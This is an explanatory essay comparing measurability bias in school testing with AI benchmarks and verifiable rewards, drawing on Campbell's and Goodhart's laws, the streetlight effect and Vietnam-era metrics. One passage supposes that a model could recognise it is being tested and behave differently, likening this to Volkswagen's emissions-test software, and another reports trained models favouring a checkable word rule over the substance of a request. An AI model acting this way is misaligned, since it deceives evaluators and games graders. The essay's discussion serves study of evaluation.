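# Measurability bias in evaluation: what school testing and machine learning benchmarks have in common

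## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Measurability bias is the tendency to give a quality more weight because it is easy to measure, rather than because it matters more. Consider a chatbot's reply to an upset customer. A few lines of code can check whether the reply has fewer than 100 words, but no comparable program can check whether it is tactful. A person can read the reply and judge its tact, but this takes time and another reader may disagree. A second chatbot can also judge it, but then somebody has to check the second chatbot. An evaluator with thousands of replies to mark therefore has good reason to mark length. The bias occurs when people then treat the length score as a measure of the reply's overall quality.

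Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did. Governments test pupils in reading and mathematics and attach consequences to the results, but learn little about pupils' curiosity or teamwork. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, score them largely on tasks that a program can mark. Education researchers have studied the effects of test pressure for decades, and school systems have tried several remedies. AI developers may be able to learn from this experience if the two settings are alike in the relevant ways.

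### What a test score stands for

Tact is an example of a construct, the quality that an evaluator wants to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs, which can't be measured directly, with criteria, which can. For example, mathematical reasoning is a construct, and accuracy on the questions in one linear algebra textbook is a criterion. Anything used to stand in for a construct is a proxy. Suppose an AI system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That is reasonable evidence that it would do well on the textbook questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

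Most tests also cover only a small part of what their scores stand for. Daniel Koretz (2008) illustrates this in *Measuring Up* with an invented vocabulary test. A magazine editor wants interns with strong vocabularies. Applicants know far too many words to test them all, so the editor picks 40. The whole range of words is the domain, and the 40 are a sample from it. Words that no applicant knows, such as "siliculose", or that every applicant knows, such as "bath", wouldn't help to rank them, so the editor looks for words like "feckless", which only some applicants know. If the words are well chosen, 40 are enough to rank the applicants fairly well.

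Koretz then imagines that someone stops every applicant on the way in and teaches them the 40 words. Scores rise sharply, but vocabularies barely change, and the ranking now reflects who paid attention during the lesson, even though there was nothing wrong with the words. Testing specialists call this score inflation, meaning a rise in scores larger than the improvement in the construct they stand for.

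Developing a real school test involves the same steps on a larger scale. Officials define the domain in a blueprint, deciding such things as what "eighth-grade mathematics" includes and how much algebra should count relative to geometry. Item writers draft questions to fit the blueprint, along with the wrong options for multiple-choice items, and developers settle the difficulty and the scoring rules. "Standardized" means only that all pupils face the same tasks under the same conditions with the same scoring, although people often use the word for multiple-choice or commercial tests. The sample of questions is still small, even when a great deal depends on the results. For years Massachusetts required students to pass tests in mathematics and English to receive a high school diploma, and the part of the mathematics test that determined whether they passed had 42 items.

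The diploma is an example of stakes, the rewards or penalties that depend on a score. Stakes can apply to schools as well as students. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in 2002, US states tested pupils every year in reading and mathematics, and schools that kept missing their targets could face penalties. This use of scores is called school accountability. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll, which also relies on a small sample, and said that sampling is not a major problem when stakes are low. High stakes give schools a strong incentive to concentrate on the content that the test samples.

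Koretz also describes a different kind of gap, in which some goals of education, such as the motivation to learn or the ability to work in groups, are hardly suited to large-scale testing at all. A better sample of algebra questions would make the algebra score more trustworthy but would not measure motivation.

### How a benchmark works, and how its grader can train a model

An AI benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. A simple example is IFEval, which researchers at Google released in November 2023 to measure how well language models follow instructions. Their paper, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), notes that human marking is slow and expensive, and that the standard for judging an instruction like "write with a funny tone" is very unclear. The researchers therefore used only instructions that a short program can check.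 The test's 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, including word limits, required keywords and a ban on commas.

To run the benchmark, an evaluator sends each prompt to a model and passes the reply to a program that grades it without human judgement. The score is the percentage of passes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. Even these checks can be disputed. If a model puts a required closing sentence in bold, for example, the formatting marks can make a simple comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues added a looser score, calculated after removing formatting and the first or last line, but conceded that some replies pass despite breaking a word limit.

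One of their sample prompts asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and tells the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The sample reply repeats the request, proposes "Timey-Wimey 5:28" and explains at some length why this is funny. The grader checks only the repetition, so the score doesn't depend on whether the name is funny.

Developers and outside testers then rank models by score in a public table called a leaderboard. Much of what is at stake in AI testing is the customers and attention that a high rank can bring. Leaderboards have done some good. Salaudeen and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with giving universities and companies a common yardstick, and cite evidence that methods that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too.

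The program that marks a benchmark can also help to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. A score that an automatic grader computes for this purpose is called a verifiable reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credits the model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the method. The method is cheap and needs no human markers.

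In the version used to train DeepSeek-R1, the grader gives each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts for about +1.7 and each fail for about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the two that passed. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The calculation leaves out any quality that the grader does not check.

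*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when software tests serve as the grader, a failed test is evidence that a program is wrong, while a pass means only that the tests found no fault of the kinds they cover. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality even where objective checking is possible.

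In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of check for both training and evaluation. They rewarded models for following IFEval's instruction types and 29 new ones, and the IFEval score of a small Tülu 3 model rose from 82.4 to 92.2. The training also affected what models prioritized. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, models with this training tended to prioritize the word rule over the recipe, while many other models did the reverse.

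### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979, first circulated in 1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws, the first being that the indicator stops being accurate and the second that the activity it measures changes for the worse.

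His example from policing shows both. Some US police departments judged their work by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which made the figure wrong. Efforts to raise the rate also damaged justice, though less directly. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that some of these confessions were false.

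Campbell thought the law held for schools. In his view, achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but they lost that value and distorted education once scores became the goal. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to how much pupils' scores rose taught them the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors defended themselves by saying the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test.

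Campbell acknowledged that most of this evidence was anecdotal. The law is a generalization from cases, and it gives no rate at which an indicator becomes less reliable. It applies to indicators that are used to make decisions. Campbell observed that Chicagoans distrusted the city's voting figures, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted census figures, which had few. Votes had long decided jobs and money, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

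The corruption of an indicator and the distortion of a process can also happen separately. A school that drops music to make room for arithmetic may still report accurate arithmetic scores. A head teacher who alters answer sheets falsifies the scores without changing the lessons. A second test would expose the altered sheets, but it would not restore the music lessons.

Goodhart's law is closely related to Campbell's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. Most people know the law in a later, broader wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark that broad readings have perhaps made the term ambiguous, and that Campbell arguably formulated the idea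 first. The popular wording covers only what happens to the indicator, so Campbell's law is the better guide to what happens to the police work or the teaching.

Campbell's law describes how people respond to a measure, but problems can arise earlier, when the measure is chosen or used. In the streetlight effect, evaluators choose a measure by looking where checking is easy, even if the answer probably lies elsewhere. In the McNamara fallacy, named after the US defense secretary Robert McNamara, decision-makers use only the measured quantities and treat everything else as unimportant or absent. Campbell's law applies once people whose rewards depend on the measure start working toward it. Choosing a better measure does not solve that problem, as Koretz's 40 well-chosen words show. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats finding a metric close to the real goal and protecting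 it from gaming as distinct, though related, problems.

### Pupils, teachers and examiners in AI

In the comparison with schools, the model is the pupil and the developer, which trains it, is the teacher. The developer is often the examiner too, because it runs the test and publishes the score. Benchmark writers are the exam board.

These jobs overlap more than they would in a public examination system. Zhou and colleagues worked at Google and tested a Google model on their own benchmark, though it did much worse than GPT-4, so favouritism is not much of a concern in that case. Pyatkin and colleagues report that most developers publish IFEval scores for their models, and that many of their technical reports have a section on how they improved at this kind of task. Developers usually do this by generating practice material. For one model, Nemotron-4 340B, the developer built that material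 from IFEval's own instruction types, which is similar to drilling pupils on past papers.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because narrower teaching harms the pupil, while narrower training mainly harms the people who use the model.

Other differences directly affect whether a remedy from schools would work for AI developers. One is that a developer can copy a model and test it again at little cost. Each fresh copy has no memory of earlier attempts, unlike a pupil resitting an exam. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the business of building training tasks, and several said that a useful task is one on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 tries, which is far more attempts than a school could ask of a child.

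A developer can also train a model directly on the measure. A school test affects pupils through teachers, who may ignore it or teach what they think best. With a verifiable reward, training uses the grader's output directly to update the model. Other benchmark scores change a model only if a developer builds the test, or something like it, into training or into decisions about training. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it, which is too strong a claim about benchmarks in general.

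An exam board can set a new paper each year for pupils who haven't sat the old one, but benchmark items on the public internet can enter the training data of every later model. According to Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training set. One defence is a held-out test, whose owners keep its items from anyone who builds or trains the system. Pyatkin and colleagues built their benchmark, IFBench, from user prompts that had never been public, but they then published it, so that protection has presumably weakened since.

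A model may recognize that it is being tested. Pupils always know this, and in a mathematics exam it does no harm because the examiner wants to see their best work. But AI evaluators often want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use, and the result can be invalid if the model recognizes the test. The essay compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance during them. A model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

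The remaining difference is legal. School authorities can make every public school give the same test, but no law appears to oblige AI developers to use a particular benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues point to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A model in the higher class brings its developer heavier obligations, which could give the developer a reason to want a low score. But for most purposes, a developer who dislikes a benchmark can leave it out of the announcement, an option that schools under No Child Left Behind did not have.

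## Why evaluation gathers where checking is cheap

Benchmark writers also choose what to test, and most of the popular benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark. This looks like a case of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who looks for his house key under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped it some distance away.

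The philosopher Abraham Kaplan told the joke in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on research methods. He called the mistake the drunkard's search and thought it spoiled much work in behavioural science. The joke is older than his book. *I'm looking here because the light is better (1932)* (O'Toole, 2013) reported a version from the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, in which a man who has lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square.

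Unlike the drunk looking under the lamp, scientists and benchmark authors know that the easiest place to look isn't always the best one. An economic model shows how a group of sensible people can still end up looking in the easiest place.

### How one decent option can stop a search

In the working paper *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024, revised 2025), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues imagine a group of people choosing among projects, each of which has a low, medium or high value. They all know how common each value is, but not which project has which value.

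The search lasts two periods. In the first, people choose projects in turn and can see what others have already picked. Once everyone has chosen, they all learn the value of every project that somebody tried. In the second period they choose again and can switch to the best project found. Several people can share a project without reducing its value, and each person's earnings are the sum of the two periods.

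Suppose there are five people and five projects. A project is worth 0 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.25 and 10 with probability 0.15, so an untried project is worth 2.5 on average. If nobody knows anything at the start, all the projects look equally good, so people lose nothing by spreading out, and they try all five. The chance that at least one is worth 10 is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Each person earns 2.5 on average in the first period and about 7.0 in the second, when everyone moves to the best project, for a total of about 9.5.

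Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 4. Someone who tries an unknown project instead gives up 1.5 on average in the first period. There is a 15% chance of finding a 10, which would add 6 in the second period, so searching is worth 0.9 on average to the person who does it. That is less than 1.5, so nobody searches. All five choose the known project twice and earn 8 each, and the chance of finding a 10 falls to zero.

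The group would have done better if somebody had searched. A discovery is public, so one person's search is worth 0.9 to each of the five, or 4.5 in total. But the searcher gives up 1.5 and gets back only 0.9, so each person would rather wait for someone else to search, which economists call free-riding.

The same arithmetic for the other possible starting points gives:

| What everyone knows at the start | Average earnings per person | Chance of finding a project worth 10 |
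|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 56% |
| One project is worth 0 | 8.8 | 48% |
| One project is worth 4 | 8.0 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | 20.0 | 100% |

In this example, the group is better off learning that a project is worthless than learning that it is fairly good. But if high-value projects were common, people would look for them without being pushed, and if they were extremely rare, the group would be right to settle for the known project. With the chance of a 4 held at 25%, the known project does harm only when the chance of a 10 is between about 10% and 19%.

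Competition also weakens the effect. If a project pays only the first three people who choose it, the other two have to choose other projects, and the chance of finding a 10 rises from zero to about 28%. If it pays only one person, the other four try all the unknown projects, so the known one no longer discourages exploration.

### Evidence from a game and from genetics

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with 180 participants in December 2024. Groups of five searched five mountains, each of which hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively in one version. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of hiding a ruby and a 20% chance of hiding a diamond. In some rounds the players began with no information, and in others they could see what one mountain contained.

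Showing the players a ruby reduced the group's earnings by only about 5% compared with showing them nothing, but it reduced discovery much more. When a round contained a diamond, groups with no information always found it, while groups that had seen a ruby found it 45.5% of the time. After adjusting for differences between sessions and rounds, the estimated reduction was 56%. Because its income falls only slightly, a group may not notice that it is missing most of the discoveries it would otherwise make.

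The players explored more than the model predicts. Fully self-interested players who had seen a ruby would never have searched the other mountains, so they would never have found a diamond. The real groups explored 45% of those mountains. Players who disliked risk were more likely to stay with the ruby.

The researchers also varied the competition by limiting how many players could profit from a mountain. When only three could, seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, but groups were still about 24 percentage points less likely to find a diamond. This estimate comes from only 90 rounds and is weak evidence by itself. When only one player could profit, seeing a ruby made no difference to discovery, as the model predicts.

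Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory, in the search for genes that cause disease. There are more than 19,000 candidate genes, and scientists can read each other's results. One of their examples is Tangier disease, which causes very low HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and identified the cause by 1991, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

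Two cases are weak evidence, so the researchers turned to a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They compared diseases whose best lead before 2000 was of medium strength with diseases that had only weak leads. According to the paper's introduction, the study covers 3,864 diseases, and a medium lead made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years. The paper's main results differ, covering 4,760 diseases and showing a reduction of 10.5 points and a delay of 1.7 years. A figure of 16.5 points appears only for diseases that few scientists study. In all these results, medium leads made breakthroughs less likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

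Another possible explanation is that some diseases have no strong gene to find, in which case scientists were right to stay with a medium one. To check this, Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases with a breakthrough by 2019, and found that medium leads were still associated with longer delays. They also used the fact that genes with a counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study. Such genes appear in publications 2.6 years earlier on average, whether or not they matter for a particular disease. Diseases with more of these genes as medium leads had fewer breakthroughs. The estimated effect was 60 percentage points, but the comparison group included diseases that had already had their breakthrough, so this figure doesn't isolate the harm of having a medium lead rather than a weak one.

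Among the diseases with the most researchers, the estimated reduction was only 4 points. This fits the prediction about competition, but the margin of error is too wide for the result to confirm it.

### Why benchmark authors choose automatic grading

Benchmark authors face a choice similar to the one Hoelzemann and colleagues studied, although that study did not cover benchmarks. A test of whether a model keeps to a word limit will work, and other researchers will accept the scores. Someone else may spend a year trying to develop a reliable test of tact and fail. If the test works, every developer can use it, including those who took no risk.

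There may also be little money for measuring what is hard to check. *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* describes language models repeatedly writing text that patients could find upsetting. Reiter, who wrote it and works on AI for supporting patients, had been trying without success to get support for benchmarks in this area.

The most obvious advantage of automatic grading is that once a grading program exists, marking another thousand replies costs almost nothing, so a developer can test every new version of a model.

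A program also gives the same reply the same mark every time. Zhou and colleagues designed IFEval, the benchmark that checks instructions such as word limits and comma bans, partly because human marks depend on who does the marking. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which extends the IFEval approach to images and to Chinese, adds that marks from a language model are hard to reproduce too.

Repeatable marks are also easier to compare. Zhou and colleagues published their prompts and grading code, so two laboratories can run the same test without coordinating and put their scores in one table. Finally, a developer can reuse the grading code to supply verifiable rewards in training.

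IFEval still needed a good deal of human work, but this went into preparing the prompts, and nobody had to read the replies. The researchers began with ordinary requests and added one to three randomly chosen instructions to each. Some combinations made no sense, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove these, and used a model again to vary the wording. They then checked and edited the prompts by hand, one at a time.

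In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei describes preparing answers or tests in advance as a general way to make tasks easier to check. A competition mathematics problem is hard to mark, for example, but becomes trivial once the marker has the answer. Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but a good set of software tests can check it in seconds. This approach doesn't work for every task. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

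Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties help: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. A test of tact would lack the first property, because sensible readers disagree about what is tactful.

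As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. AI's success on these benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems. If tests of hard-to-check qualities rarely become popular, there is little record of how quickly AI has improved at those qualities to compare it with.

Researchers also prefer cheap checking when they choose between automatic graders. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, lists the usual methods as multiple choice, checking a number and running software tests. These methods differ in cost. SWE-bench tests a wider range of software work than HumanEval, but Reiter notes that many researchers test coding with HumanEval, a simpler and less meaningful benchmark, because SWE-bench is complex and expensive to run.

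IFEval shows how ease of checking can affect a test's content. Zhou and colleagues chose instructions they thought were "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications", so an instruction could qualify even if people don't often ask for it. One type of instruction limits how many times a particular letter appears, and another requires the whole reply to be in capitals. The researchers hoped to bring later versions closer to real use.

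Other researchers can then take the benchmark's name more literally than its contents justify. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on the dangers of advanced models, uses IFEval as its measure of "instruction following". Separate evidence is needed to show whether skill at following checkable instructions carries over to others, such as a request to be tactful. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42, who builds benchmarks, accepts that they often cover a narrow part of an ability because authors need tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check. shash42 considers this a practical compromise and suggests giving benchmarks more accurate names. That would help readers, but the rest of the ability would still be untested.

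### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

If authors favour what is easy to check, their benchmarks should cluster in some kinds of work and be scarce in others. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 43 AI agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks in total. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by using a web browser or editing files.

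The researchers compared these tasks with O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and what people do in them. The database groups 1,016 occupations into 23 families, such as legal work or management, and separately divides work into skills, such as getting information or coordinating with colleagues. A language model, GPT-5, read each benchmark task and assigned it to every category that applied, by both occupation and skill. The researchers then compared the results with government figures on employment and pay.

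To save money, they mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks. For large benchmarks, they added small batches of tasks until new batches reached few new parts of the maps. They repeated the sampling 500 times with the tasks in different orders, and it usually stopped at about the same point.

The tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. This job family accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although Wang and colleagues classified 88% of management work as digital, meaning that an AI agent could in principle attempt it. Legal work made up 0.3% of the examples and was 70% digital, while architecture and engineering made up 0.7% and was 71% digital. Law's low share is less surprising than management's because law employs relatively few people. Management is also one of the job families with the highest total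 pay.

The benchmarks covered skills just as unevenly. They concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when skills are weighted by how much they matter in each job. Few tasks involved interacting with other people, which is part of almost every job. Two benchmarks in the collection did test social interaction, so such tests are possible.

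A task can also belong to an occupation without being much like the job. About 27% of the tasks needed only one skill, and only 8.5% drew on more than three families of work. Wang and colleagues found that tasks written by people, such as those in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, tended to be more varied than automatically generated ones.

People who checked the mapping mostly agreed with it. The main text reports a check of 90 tasks, in which two people and the model agreed about 91% of the time on occupations and 89% on skills. An appendix reports a larger check, with three graduate students and 20 tasks from each benchmark, and gives agreement of 92% and 93%. The two accounts don't match, but both suggest that roughly nine in ten assignments were sound. Many disagreements came from vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or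 programming. Errors on this scale could easily change a figure as small as 0.3%, but they could not produce the concentration in computing.

Other features of the study make the exact shares hard to interpret. The percentages for management and law refer to 19,179 examples, which is more than the number of tasks in the sample. The paper doesn't explain this total, but tasks that belong to several families may be counted more than once. Three benchmarks contain about 68% of all the tasks but make up only 14% of the sample, so the shares would look different if every task counted equally. Neither way of counting would show how much attention developers give each benchmark, and one famous coding test may influence them more than a dozen obscure ones.

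The study also leaves out single-step tests, such as answering a legal question, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many neglected kinds of work already have plenty of these. Physical work is also hard to judge, because few robotics benchmarks describe their tasks in ordinary language. The concentration on programming may be less narrow than it appears, since people use software to do many other jobs.

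Wang and colleagues conclude that methodological convenience explains the pattern better than employment or economic value does. This is an inference, because they did not measure how easy each kind of work is to check. Benchmark authors are mostly computer scientists, who know programming better than law, and law firms can't readily publish their clients' files. Both factors would also push benchmarks toward programming and away from law. Convenience is still a plausible part of the explanation, particularly because management is a large and highly digital field in which good work is hard to mark.

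### Whether benchmarks decide which research survives

The streetlight effect influences what benchmarks test, and it may also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that benchmarks have become the field's main way of deciding which work deserves support, and that useful ideas may be abandoned as a result.

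The term exaptation comes from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and became useful for another. For example, bones that once formed part of the jaw became part of the mammalian ear. Ideas can change purpose in the same way. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw images quickly, and the same chips later made it practical to train large neural networks. To find a new use, an idea has to survive the years when it doesn't look competitive.

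Lotfi and colleagues think that benchmarks make this harder. When success means a higher score on a shared test, researchers with more computing power have an advantage, which affects who stays in the field. Those who stay have reason to choose projects that will raise a score soon. A new approach also has to compete with methods that people have spent years tuning. And no benchmark can reward an idea for a use that nobody has thought of yet.

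Machine translation is one example. Researchers had published neural approaches by 1997, but statistical methods did better on the benchmarks for many years. Neural translation overtook them once computing power, data and training methods had improved. Another example is the LSTM, a type of neural network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Much of the field soon moved to support vector machines, a rival technique, and the LSTM attracted little attention for years before companies used it in voice assistants.

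These examples are weaker than they may seem, because all of the ideas survived. The translation case shows at most a delay, and some of that delay was reasonable, since neural translation worked less well on the hardware and data of the time. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmark results eventually showed its value. They also discuss the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

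There is also a strong case that shared benchmarks made AI research better. By Lotfi and colleagues' own account, researchers in the field's first three decades had competing theories of intelligence and no agreed way to tell which was making progress. Periods of excitement ended in disappointment and funding cuts. From the late 1980s, funders such as DARPA, the US defence research agency, encouraged researchers to work on common tasks with shared data, held-out tests and automatic scoring. Researchers could then compare any two methods directly.

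The statistician David Donoho calls a later form of this arrangement "frictionless reproducibility". As Lotfi and colleagues summarize his argument, shared data, shared code and open competition let researchers build on each other's work with very little coordination. Researchers don't have to rebuild a rival's system or argue about whose test was fairer. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht, commenting on Donoho, compares machine learning to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm", in which many researchers try small variations at once and the field keeps what scores well. He thinks the field fixates on goals that allow this kind of step-by-step improvement and ignores the others.

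Donoho and Recht can both be right. Shared benchmarks can speed up work on the problems they cover while drawing people away from problems they don't. They can also help an unfashionable idea win over sceptics who could otherwise go on disagreeing. In 2012 a neural network won so clearly on ImageNet, a shared test of image recognition, that many sceptics changed their minds.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks selected neural networks only after a few researchers had kept working on them through long periods when most of the field had lost interest. They concede that nobody can count the ideas that were lost, because nobody knows what those ideas would have become. Instead, they cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers by Klinger and colleagues, who found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Benchmarks are only one possible cause. Others are the cost of computing, the influence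 of large companies, and a sensible shift toward methods that work.

Their argument is more persuasive about AI safety. People can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird or who won a game of Go, but they don't agree nearly as well on what would make an AI system safe or aligned with human values. Researchers have proposed measures, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, but they have much less experience judging whether a better score means a safer system. If the field settles on such a measure early because it is convenient, people with other ideas about safety may find it harder to get their work published or funded.

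One objection is that safety research needs more measurement. Training on human feedback, for instance, succeeded partly because researchers could evaluate the results. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the field should develop safety metrics, but they object to using them as the main test of which research deserves support before anyone has shown that the metrics track safety. They propose that conferences also accept some papers for their originality or clarity, even if those papers don't improve any score.

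## How the unmeasured drops out of decisions

A convenient measure does little harm while people remember what it leaves out. In a 1971 speech to sales executives in New York, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described four steps by which people forget, a mistake he called the McNamara fallacy.

| Step | What people do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure whatever is easy to measure | Nothing yet, if they know the picture is incomplete |
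| 2 | Disregard the rest, or give it an arbitrary number | The total is now incomplete or partly invented |
| 3 | Presume that the rest is unimportant | They judge importance by ease of measurement, which is no guide to it |
| 4 | Say that the rest doesn't exist | They treat missing data as proof of absence, so nobody has a reason to look |

Yankelovich thought the first step was fine as far as it went. He called the last one suicide.

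### Counting the dead in Vietnam

The usual example of the fallacy is the Vietnam War. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, contrasts it with the Normandy campaign of 1944, when Allied commanders could judge progress by the territory captured. Vietnam had no front line, so holding ground did not show who was winning.

General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. *In Retrospect*, the 1995 memoir that former defense secretary McNamara wrote with VanDemark, explains that the body count would help show when the war had reached this "crossover point".

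Units in the field reported their own counts, and senior officers judged commanders partly by the results. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam, 61% of those who replied said the counts were often inflated.

The counts could also include civilians. In Operation Speedy Express, which began in late 1968, the army reported more than 10,000 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons. An army inspector general estimated that the operation caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The shortage of weapons suggests that units reported many of these people as enemy dead. If so, deaths that should have counted against the operation improved its score.

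Even an accurate count would not have shown whether the United States was winning. In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland concluded that the war had reached the crossover point, while CIA analysts reported that the communists were still expanding their forces. McNamara later accepted that the CIA had been right about the enemy's staying power. He also pointed out that enemy troops largely controlled their losses by choosing when and where to fight.

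### Grading the hamlets

The army tried to measure the support of rural people, though this was harder to count than bodies. Daddis rejects the common story that the army relied on body counts alone. Officers also collected figures on village security, the training of South Vietnamese troops, economic projects and, later, public attitudes. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, there were dozens of reporting systems.

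One of these was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967 at McNamara's request. Every month, US advisers graded each hamlet in their district from A to E, with a separate category for those controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The criteria included security, schools, health care, welfare and how well the government responded to what people wanted. The system therefore measured some qualities that a body count leaves out.

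Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, checked the grades against the views of hamlet residents. Students from Saigon interviewed 543 residents and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers turned the answers into grades on the same scale. They then calculated correlations between the two sets of grades, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

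The correlation between the advisers' grades and the residents' was 0.07. Agreement was better on security, where the advisers' grades had a correlation of 0.53 with both the hamlet chiefs' and the researchers'. On development, which covered matters such as schools and welfare, the correlation was 0.30 with the chiefs' grades and 0.14 with the researchers'. The advisers were also more optimistic than the others about development, though not about security.

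Pool and colleagues still judged the system "basically sound", partly because the advisers' average grade was within one letter of the residents' grade in 68.9% of hamlets. This test is easy to pass, since by the researchers' own calculation, chance alone would have produced 66.8%.

The interviews were also limited, because residents could answer questions on only 16 of the system's 35 topics, and Pool and colleagues warned that the comparison grades were unreliable. They found no sign that advisers inflated their grades, so poor information is a likelier cause of the disagreement. Of the 40 advisers in the study, 22 knew no Vietnamese, and the sources that advisers named did not include ordinary residents. Advisers who thought their district was dangerous tended to visit fewer of its hamlets. Danger also kept the interviewers out of hamlets in the two lowest categories, so the study did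 not test the grades where the advisers' information was probably worst.

A later version of the system combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 to 5, which air force planners used as one factor in assigning weekly bombing missions. The computer rounded the score to a whole number before printing it, so hamlets at 2.6 and 3.4 both appeared as 3.

CNA, a US defence research organisation, concludes that the emphasis on numbers excluded qualitative judgement. Daddis offers a slightly different diagnosis, that the army had "too many metrics but not enough meaningful metrics" and that officers rarely decided which were essential. On his account, a quality can be left out of a decision even after somebody has measured it, because it is one of hundreds of figures that nobody has ranked by importance.

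### How far McNamara believed the figures

In a well-known story from 1962, the air force general Edward Lansdale told McNamara that McNamara's list of measures left out the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled this in, then erased it and sarcastically told Lansdale that he couldn't measure it. If the story is accurate, McNamara clearly dismissed those feelings because they were hard to measure.

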